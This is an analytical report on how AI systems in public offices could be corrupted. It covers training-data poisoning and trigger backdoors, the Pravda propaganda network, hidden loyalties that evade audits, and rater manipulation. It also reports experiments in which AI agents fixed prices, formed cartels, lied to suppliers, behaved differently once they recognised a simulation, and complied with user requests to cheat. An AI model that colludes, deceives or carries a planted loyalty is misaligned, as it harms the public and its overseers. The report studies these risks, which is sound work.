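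At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1 per cent of that text would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Training on the documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. In smaller experiments with existing models, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. In some, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In others, a model trained on a small set of examples complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

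Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to teach models to produce gibberish, which would not help a builder who wants a permit. They did not test whether that many documents could teach a model something subtler, such as a preference for one firm's bids, or whether the gibberish would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also found that further training on clean text weakened the language-switching trigger. The result shows that a model's size is a poor defence against planted text, but it does not establish how many documents someone would need to plant to get a favourable decision.

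### Getting text past the filters

A poisoned document can affect a model only if the developer trains on it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on someone else's web page would reach a model. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. They then simulated planted comments rather than posting any. About 72 per cent survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters that remove poor material. The chance of getting a comment into the training data through a randomly chosen page is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.

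At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Automated software could manage this, according to Graf and colleagues, although websites may block more attempts than the simulation allowed for. Advertisements didn't work because the archive doesn't store their text.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data planted with text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model preferred the favoured company 52.5 per cent of the time without the planted text, and 71.5 per cent of the time when that text made up 0.1 per cent of its training data. After the model had also trained on ordinary examples of helpful answers, the increase was 2.6 percentage points instead of 19.

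Even the smallest dose in this experiment, 0.001 per cent, was roughly 10,000 short comments for the largest model. At a 0.13 per cent success rate, planting that many would take nearly 8 million attempts. A smaller dose might have worked, but the figure of 250 doesn't carry over from a gibberish trigger to a commercial preference.

Planted opinions are harder to remove from training data than gibberish, because a plausible sentence praising a firm looks like any other sentence. Some developers have another model rewrite their training text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed the cruder attacks but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies intact.

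### Cheaper than a bribe, but less certain

A builder who bribes a permit officer needs the officer's agreement and risks being reported. Planting text in the training data of an AI system that reviews permits requires no one's agreement, and no official takes money or knows it has happened. One successful attempt could affect every later decision the system makes.

A bribe, however, secures a particular decision, whereas planted text has only a chance of slightly shifting the model's decisions. Suppose a property developer expects to file 1,200 applications while a council uses a model, and each approval is worth 10,000. Raising his approval rate by two percentage points would be worth 0.02 × 1,200 × 10,000 = 240,000. If planted text has a 5 per cent chance of achieving this, its expected value to him is 12,000. Two bribes at the officer's threshold of 7,000 would cost him 14,000 and bring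 him two permits worth 20,000 in total.

If 20 councils use the same model and he builds as much in each, the text is worth 240,000 to him. Poisoning therefore suits parties whose interests span many offices, such as large companies, industries and governments.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. It has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the sites seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers' article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks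 flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers only to a "potential intent".

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story 33.55 per cent of the time, debunked it 48.22 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave no answer (infoDOCKET, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported the disinformation, and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for asking obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it.

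The researchers attributed the remaining cases to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Nearly all the citations of Pravda came in reply to very specific questions that matched its stories, and the researchers argued that successful grooming would have affected answers more widely. This inference seems weak, because a propagandist would do best on subjects that nobody else is writing about. An article in Lawfare similarly describes disinformation as exploiting data voids, so grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. The low rates are stronger evidence against grooming, although they come from a small study.

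Neither test settles whether Pravda has influenced training, because chatbots can also find its articles through a web search. A company can quickly block a site from its chatbot's searches, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined training material directly and found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023.

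Older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that operation. A Chinese-linked network had built many of its sites in a way that left the archive with empty pages.

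DFRLab overstated its evidence when it predicted that the Pravda pages would "almost certainly" skew future models and said that only a complete retraining can repair a poisoned model. The archive holds billions of pages, and developers filter it. Souly's and Graf's experiments also both showed that later training can weaken planted behaviour.

Some developers already filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers exclude blacklisted disinformation sites and reduce the amount of Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissent. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives discretion to whoever keeps the blacklist. A company could influence a model by getting a critic's website blacklisted, which would keep that site's criticism out of the training data.

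### Influence that nobody planned

The strongest evidence that a powerful institution has changed widely used models concerns Chinese state media, not a secret campaign. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 million Chinese-language documents in an open training collection with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64 per cent of the documents matched closely, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most readers and filters would not have recognised the source.

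To test whether such text matters, the researchers further trained an open model on it, then gave the model ordinary training as an assistant. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Unlike the company preferences in Graf's experiment, this slant remained strong after the assistant training, perhaps because that training was in English.

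The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in a common language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for questions unrelated to China. Across 37 other countries, models tended to favour governments more in the local language where the press was less free.

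The results of each study have other possible explanations, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. If so, it isn't corruption by Lessig's definition, which requires a strategic influence. It would become corruption if a state began publishing to steer the models that public offices use, which would require little change to what the state already does.

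Offices that work in less common languages may be the most exposed, because an interested party needs far less text to dominate a small set of training data than a large one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

### Raters who exaggerate

People who rate a model's answers can mislead a developer without planting a trigger or inventing a fact. They only need to exaggerate.

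Suppose five people rate how lenient a permit model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer trains it to match the mean. Four of them want 5. The fifth works for a building firm and wants 7. If everyone is honest, the mean is (4 × 5 + 7) / 5 = 5.4. If the fifth person reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to what he wants. He would report 15 if the scale allowed it, which would bring the mean to 7. If he reports 10, the others could bring the mean down to 5 by each reporting 3.75, but then none of the five ratings would be honest.

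The median, or middle rating, is 5 whether he reports 7 or 10, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. But a median can't protect the office from an organised majority. If three of the five raters worked for the firm and honestly wanted 7, the median would be 7, higher than the mean of 6.2.

Real training is more complicated, because a model's behaviour varies in many ways at once. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, software infers what they value, and the developer adjusts the model to provide more of it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when raters choose dishonestly to get a model they prefer. It proves that, under one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's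 example, the rater pretends to value a feature that nobody cares about, because the software's response to that feature also moves the model his way on things he does care about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can provide no more than 1/k of the best achievable average benefit in some cases. The proof relies on a known voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce a poor outcome, because the favoured voter may want what everyone else dislikes, or both options may be bad.

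This is a worst case, and it doesn't apply to the median in the leniency example because there is only one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues extended the idea by taking a separate median for each feature. Their method is approximately strategyproof if the model can adjust each feature independently and the ratings cover enough kinds of behaviour. They proved a limit on how much a rater can gain by lying, and this limit halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. But a real permit office may not meet the first condition, because the features of a decision often conflict. For example, a model can't always be both faster and more thorough.

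These are mathematical results rather than observations of dishonest raters. Most paid raters have little stake in the answers they judge, unlike builders who rate a permit system.

### Loyalties built in by a developer or a state

A developer already controls every stage of training, and a government may be able to pressure the developer. Either could try to give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in most cases but favours a particular person, company or country when it matters.

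Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed that a crude version of this is possible. They trained three open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to encourage harmful acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. In test conversations, the models did so about 70 per cent of the time with such users and at most 2.5 per cent of the time with others.

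The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models from outside, as a customer would have to. Five standard techniques never exposed it when the tester did not know who the beneficiary was, and the best detection rate was only 17 per cent when the tester did. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI system rated samples of the training conversations for signs of trouble, and even when only about 3 per cent of the data was poisoned, one of the three samples it rated most suspicious was poisoned. That result rests on very few samples, and Lamerton and Roger warn that careful attackers might disguise their data.

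The experiment also suggests that hidden loyalties are hard to build well. The researchers used about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a simple trigger phrase took fewer than 1,000. The loyalty was less reliable in unfamiliar conversations, and the models with more diluted training data showed it in at most 3 of 100 automated audit conversations. A well-funded developer might do better, but a larger project would involve more employees who could expose it.

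Evidence from real products is weaker. Waight and colleagues mention that answers from DeepSeek's R1 model closely matched the Chinese government's preferences, and that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. These cases suggest that states and companies can shape models to suit themselves, but the public noticed both, so they are poor examples of a hidden loyalty. The partiality that Finke and Casper measured in models from four companies was small and may have been accidental. A developer that runs the model for its customers can more easily change the system prompt and later change it back. Building a loyalty into the model makes more sense if customers will run it on their own computers.

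Auditors can look for a loyalty by testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition and comparing the results, though the number of tests grows quickly. Testing 500 beneficiaries under 200 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 2 million conversations. A council has an advantage because it knows who applies to it. If 30 firms regularly bid for its road contracts and its auditors can think of 20 suspicious conditions, they could test every combination with 12,000 conversations.

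## Do AI agents abuse institutional roles in experiments?

An AI agent might misuse its position even if nobody has given it a hidden loyalty or inserted instructions into its files. Researchers have tested this by putting ordinary models in charge of simulated ministries and shops and recording how often they broke the rules. The test closest to public office is the simulated government that Vedanta and Kumaraguru described in March 2026.

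### A government staffed by models

Each agent in the simulation played an institution, such as the treasury, the central bank or the parliament, with its own aims, powers and limits. The program that determined the consequences of their actions introduced no bribes or scandals of its own and did not let one agent dictate another's actions.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru tested six models in three structures of government. The "communist" structure had a centrally planned economy and 21 institutions, with power concentrated in a general secretary and a politburo. The "socialist" one had a mixed economy and 23 institutions, including an elected government, a parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. The "federal" one resembled the United States, with a market economy and 28 institutions, including separate branches of government and an audit office. These names are only labels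 for scenarios, and the results are not evidence about real countries. Klitgaard's formula would predict the most corruption in the communist structure, where a few bodies hold most of the power and answer to almost nobody.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the 28,112 transcript segments. It scored each from 0 to 5 on abuse of entrusted power, the link to a private benefit, concealment, and the scale of the harm. The overall score is an average of these, weighted at 30, 25, 25 and 20 per cent, so a segment with scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2 gets 3.1. A segment counted as a case of corruption if the judge labelled it corrupt with a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 and its overall score was at least 3.

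All three outcome measures record whether a run of the simulation contained at least one such segment. "Governance failure" covers 14 categories of misconduct. "Core corruption" covers eight of them, including bribery, embezzlement, fraud, rigged procurement and favouritism. "Severe core corruption" covers the same eight but requires a severity of at least 4 out of 5. Destroying audit records would count only as a governance failure, because obstruction isn't one of the eight.

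To check the judge's accuracy, at least three people rated each of 200 randomly chosen segments without seeing its verdicts. The raters agreed with one another 82 per cent of the time. A majority of them found corruption in 82 per cent of the segments that the judge flagged as corrupt, and the judge flagged 74 per cent of the segments that a majority considered corrupt. Because the judge missed more segments than it wrongly flagged, Vedanta and Kumaraguru consider their reported rates of corruption slightly too low.

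That is right for segments but may be wrong for runs, because a run had about 156 segments on average and a single flag makes the whole run count as a governance failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 1,000, then 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or 14 per cent, of clean runs would count as failures. The published check also covers only the judge's yes-or-no verdict, while the two narrower measures also depend on the category and severity it assigns.

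It is also unclear whose corruption the judge counted. One example of bribery in its instructions is "Black market fuel syndicates bribe transport officers and divert shipments." An agent that wrote this would be describing a crime by invented third parties, and might be trying to stop it. If the judge counted such passages, an institution that investigated corruption would have raised its own government's corruption rate. The federal structure, with its audit office and several regulators, could have been the most affected.

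### Does structure matter more than the model?

Vedanta and Kumaraguru's main claim is that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, at least for models whose corruption rates are not already close to 100 per cent. The table gives the percentage of runs with core corruption. The averages are simple means of the published rates.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal | Average |
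|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0 | 30.0 | 41.7 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8b | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2b | 90.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4b | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9b | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 93.3 |
| Average | 74.2 | 56.7 | 71.9 | |

The average rate, however, varies more with the model than with the structure. Changing the structure moves it by about 17 percentage points, from 57 to 74, while changing the model moves it by 77 points, from 23 to 100. Without the two largest Qwen models, whose rates are at or near 100%, the gaps are 21 points for structure and 57 for the model. Structure has the larger effect only if we compare GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, with a gap of 36 points against 26 for the model.

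GPT-5-mini was most corrupt under the communist structure, as Klitgaard's formula predicts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was most corrupt under the federal one, which had separate branches, courts and auditors. Claude was corrupt in only one run under the communist structure. Both models were least corrupt under the socialist structure, but Qwen3.5-2b was not.

Most of these percentages come from ten runs. GPT-5-mini had eight communist runs, ten socialist and twelve federal, so its 75 per cent is six of the eight communist runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result, the range of true rates that fit it reasonably well, is 35 to 97 per cent. The intervals are 7 to 65 per cent for its socialist runs and 15 to 72 per cent for its federal runs, so all three overlap. If structure made no difference, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5-mini's communist and socialist runs would still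 appear about 15 per cent of the time. Claude's gap between the socialist and federal structures is better supported. Its intervals are 0 to 31 and 26 to 88 per cent, and a gap that large would appear by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

Even if the gap is real, a council could not use it to choose a safeguard. The structures differ in their number of institutions, concentration of power, courts, auditors and economy, and any of these differences could have changed the rate. To learn whether auditors help, researchers would have to run the same government with and without them. Vedanta and Kumaraguru repeated the GPT-5-mini runs without the political labels and also ran the test in a simulated stock market. They report similar patterns but give no rates.

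They explain the Qwen results by capability, arguing that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure. Corruption rates do rise from the model with 0.8 billion parameters to the one with 4 billion. But under the socialist structure, the 9-billion model showed core corruption in 80 per cent of runs and severe core corruption in 50 per cent, while the 4-billion model showed both in every run. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more capable than all of these small models, yet had lower average rates. The gap between the two larger Qwen models could be chance, but the commercial models are hard to fit into this explanation. Their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to refuse misconduct.

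### The missing results on safeguards

The study also claims that its lightweight safeguards "reduce risk in some conditions but do not consistently prevent severe failures". One was a charter in the agents' memory that told them to take no bribes, disclose conflicts of interest, cite rules and avoid collusion. Researchers could also switch off private messages or money transfers between agents, and the software then logged any blocked attempts.

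The paper gives no corruption rates for runs with these safeguards. One table in its appendix lists the charter settings as executed, but another marks the charter as not run. Readers therefore cannot check the claim, though it may be true. Even if the rates were reported, ten runs per setting would provide little evidence. Researchers would need about 40 runs with a charter and 40 without to reliably detect that it had halved corruption from 60 to 30 per cent of runs.

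### High prices without an agreement

Economists began testing software in market roles before language models were common. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price when they faced each other repeatedly. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each possible price by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the study as part of a growing body of research on whether automated pricing can keep prices high without communication between firms. Researchers call it "autonomous algorithmic collusion" when programs do this without being designed to collude.

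High prices can last without any agreement if each seller expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two firms sell cement to a council and each earns H a week at a high price. A firm that undercuts its rival earns U for one week, and both then earn only L a week in the price war that follows. If a firm values next week's profit at a fraction d of this week's, it does better to keep the price high when

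H / (1 − d) ≥ U + dL / (1 − d) exactly when d ≥ (U − H) / (U − L).

With H = 50, U = 90 and L = 20, the threshold is 40/70, or about 0.57. Firms that set prices every week value next week's profit almost as much as this week's, so both keep the price high without needing to message each other, and the council overpays.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models quickly reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude, partly to avoid a price war. Seemingly harmless phrases in the models' instructions also greatly affected how high prices rose. A firm could therefore raise its prices by rewording a prompt, perhaps without realising it.

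Agents can avoid competing in other ways too. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models running simulated firms decided how much of several goods to produce, and they divided up the market. Fish and colleagues report that their results extend to auctions, which matter more to governments because many tenders are auctions. If AI systems wrote the bids for a road contract, a screening tool such as South Korea's BRIAS might detect signs of coordination. But competition law mostly punishes agreements, and investigators might not find one.

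### Cartels and lies in the vending business

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine and scores it on its bank balance after a year. The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. The model haggles with suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can collude openly.

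In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8, two versions later, joined fewer cartels and showed none of the earlier deception.

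The improvement did not last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this did not fully account for the difference. Its written reasoning is more troubling. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it to a rival as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

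In a July test, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks, which cost $1.50 to buy, for less than $2.15, and then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

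Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once identified price-fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds in the Arena. It also broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Customers may have gained from the broken truces, because a cartel can't keep prices high when its members cheat one another.

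In the newest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models took part in a cartel. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. But all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to negotiate the price down to $1.00. It told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

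Andon Labs called a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This test is sensible because models also recall prices incorrectly. Models did not need to be dishonest to succeed. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance of any model, about $15,500, and Andon Labs says it never lied.

These models mostly cheated for their principal rather than against it. If a council's purchasing system made up rival quotes, the council would pay less for its cement at its suppliers' expense. Whether this counts as corruption depends on the definition, but the council would have little reason to look for it.

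### People who let a machine cheat for them

The person giving the instructions may also behave worse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

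When people reported their own die rolls, 95 per cent were honest. When others delegated the reporting to a machine, the share who were honest depended on how they had to instruct it. It was about 75 per cent if they specified which number the machine should report for each roll, about 50 per cent if they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15 per cent if they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were almost the same in two experiments, with 597 and 801 participants.

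Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lowers the moral cost of cheating because nobody has to spell out the lie. A minister who asks a system for savings gives a similarly vague instruction. In the inequality for Klitgaard's permit officer, this would lower m. The experiment measured behavior, not m, but it makes our earlier assumption that acting through software halves an officer's moral cost seem less far-fetched.

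In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied. An experiment on tax evasion gave similar results.

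The researchers tested several kinds of warning to the models. The most effective was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, placed in the user's own message, but even this usually did not eliminate compliance with requests to cheat. It is also hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each form of cheating. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer. A corrupt manager who replaces his clerks with software removes employees who might have refused to take part.

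### Has anyone offered a model a bribe?

Researchers have measured many ways to sway a model, but none seems to have published an experiment that offers an AI official money to decide a case wrongly. Vedanta and Kumaraguru counted bribery as one of eight kinds of core corruption in their simulation, but their headline rates combine all eight. *Artificial Effort* (2026) comes closest. It compares how models perform with and without an offer of money for each correct answer, and with and without a request to behave like a human. This payment is more like a wage than a bribe because it rewards correct work.

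A language model might respond to a bribe even though it can't spend money, because it learns from text in which people respond to offers of money and might imitate them. The offer could work even if the person making it never paid.

In a simple test, researchers could give a model that reviews permits the same unsafe plans with and without an offer of 10,000, using an equally long, irrelevant sentence in place of the offer as a control. If the offer raised approvals from 5 to 10 per cent, about 430 applications in each group would usually be enough to detect the increase. Researchers could also vary who would receive the money, since a model might refuse a payment to itself but accept a donation to the council, and count how often the model reported the offer.

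A model's response to a bribe would depend heavily on its instructions. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied models in dictator games, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the division. The models often preferred a fair split, but the system prompt changed their choices significantly. A single bribery test would therefore cover only one set of instructions, and an office that changed the wording would have to test the model again.

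### From simulation to office

The models in Vending-Bench identified it as a simulation, and this affected some of their decisions. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The same model might pay a real customer. A model that identifies a test of its honesty could also behave better than it would in a real institutional role. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues in the Inc. Russia article that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that AI models can.

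These simulations also leave out most accountability. The Arena's management never punished anyone, so the expected penalty was zero. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, although it lied and fixed prices in other cases. Andon Labs speculates that its refusals depend on how easily others could detect the act, not on the harm. If so, audits might restrain such a model better than these tests suggest, but it would misbehave wherever the audits were weak.

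A rate per run also isn't a rate per decision. Vedanta and Kumaraguru's default run had 40 steps. If each step carried the same independent chance of core corruption, Claude's 60 per cent rate under the federal structure would mean about 2.3 per cent per step (1 − 0.977⁴⁰ ≈ 0.6). That is still too high for an office that decides 10,000 permit cases a year, but even this figure doesn't apply to such an office, because a permit decision is not a step in a story about a whole government.

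In tests with real money, AI agents have so far shown more incompetence than corruption. Futurism reports that Claude ran a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's offices and ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses, and many of the listed businesses had made four sales or fewer and were losing money, so they had no market power to abuse.

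Pricing software has already caused harm in a real market. Köbis and colleagues cite a rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price fixing. It was marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The case shows that owners will buy software marketed as a way to raise prices, but not that software will collude when its owners want it to compete. A simulation in which researchers write the instructions can't measure how many owners would buy such software.

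## What happened when Albania made an AI system a minister?

Albania went beyond simulation and made an AI system, Diella, a cabinet minister. Diella is the best-documented case of a government promising that software will make tenders honest. But no public report shows that Diella has awarded a tender, and the related corruption investigation concerns the agency that built Diella.

### From chatbot to cabinet

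Diella began work on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. By September 2025, it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Anticor.world (2025) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it using Azure OpenAI technology and Microsoft's AI models.

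On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his new cabinet. It would assess each bid for a public contract independently and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). anticor.world took this to mean that Diella would choose the winner of every tender, which would have given it the highest level of authority, the power to decide alone.

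According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama told the New York Times in January 2026 that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. He called Albania a country of cousins, where it is difficult to deal completely fairly.

The legal documents promised much less. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree on 12 September and Rama's cabinet by a second decree on 15 September. Both decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", but neither described how it would judge a tender.

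Diella has the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, who sued the government for €1 million. She says she agreed to appear as the portal's assistant but not as a minister. The government denies misusing her likeness. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella while the case continued.

### The arrests at AKSHI

In December 2025 prosecutors placed the two heads of AKSHI under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) names them as Mirlinda Karçanaj, the director general, and Hava Delibashi, her deputy. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. It accuses Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj of leading the group. Both men escaped arrest, according to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, a reprint of a Balkan Investigative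 Reporting Network report.

SPAK alleges that the group used violence and threats to make rival companies drop their complaints about tenders. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, described one such case in August 2026, which the Albanian news site 24-ore summarises in *OCCRP*. A year earlier, men in a vehicle with a police siren had seized Gerond Meçe, whose technology company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. One of the men wore a uniform and claimed to represent SPAK. Meçe said that they hooded him, threatened to kill him, and released him after he agreed to withdraw the complaints.

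Prosecutors also suspect Karçanaj of taking €200,000, "wine boxes" full of banknotes, and benefits linked to the purchase of three properties, according to Alfapress' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted anyone.

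Reports differ on some details. Koha, summarising the New York Times in January, wrote that prosecutors had not yet formally charged the two officials, so the charges probably came later. Charter97's *In Albania, The Creators Of The First Anti-corruption AI Minister* names the director as Elira Kana, which conflicts with the other accounts. Its figure of €7.4 million is for the suspect tenders, so it doesn't contradict the larger figure for seized assets. Tirana Times reported in one article that three businessmen faced travel bans and in another that they were also under house arrest.

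According to OCCRP, Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and no published evidence shows that anyone misused the system. But the portal it runs on has drawn complaints. According to one, reported by Alfapress, AKSHI disqualified the cheapest bid for a €4.5 million e-Albania contract and chose the most expensive, from a group that included Soft & Solution. Prosecutors suspect Karçanaj of favouring the same company. The complaint may be unfounded, and even if the portal was overpriced, that would not show that the software running on it had been manipulated.

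Another accusation, that Diella itself had taken €1.3 million, was a joke. BB.lv's *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025) reported it in December, but, as MEXC explains, the story came from a satirical report in which an old Casio calculator took over Diella's duties. BB.lv's version includes a lawyer's defence that his client has no body and so can't spend the money on watches or holiday homes. The joke works because people usually assume that a corrupt official must be able to enjoy the bribe.

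### Diella's work in late 2026

By late 2026 Diella's known work was still mostly on the portal. Tv Klan's *Kryeministri Rama* reports that in November citizens could request 19 services by voice and get Diella's help filling in the forms. Such a system saves people time but has little power over who wins a road contract.

In August, IntelliNews reported that Diella would eventually help monitor procurement and evaluate tenders, but that the government had not fully explained how. The government had also said that human officials would always make the final decision. Formally, this reduces Diella's role from deciding alone to advising, although officials may follow its advice without much thought.

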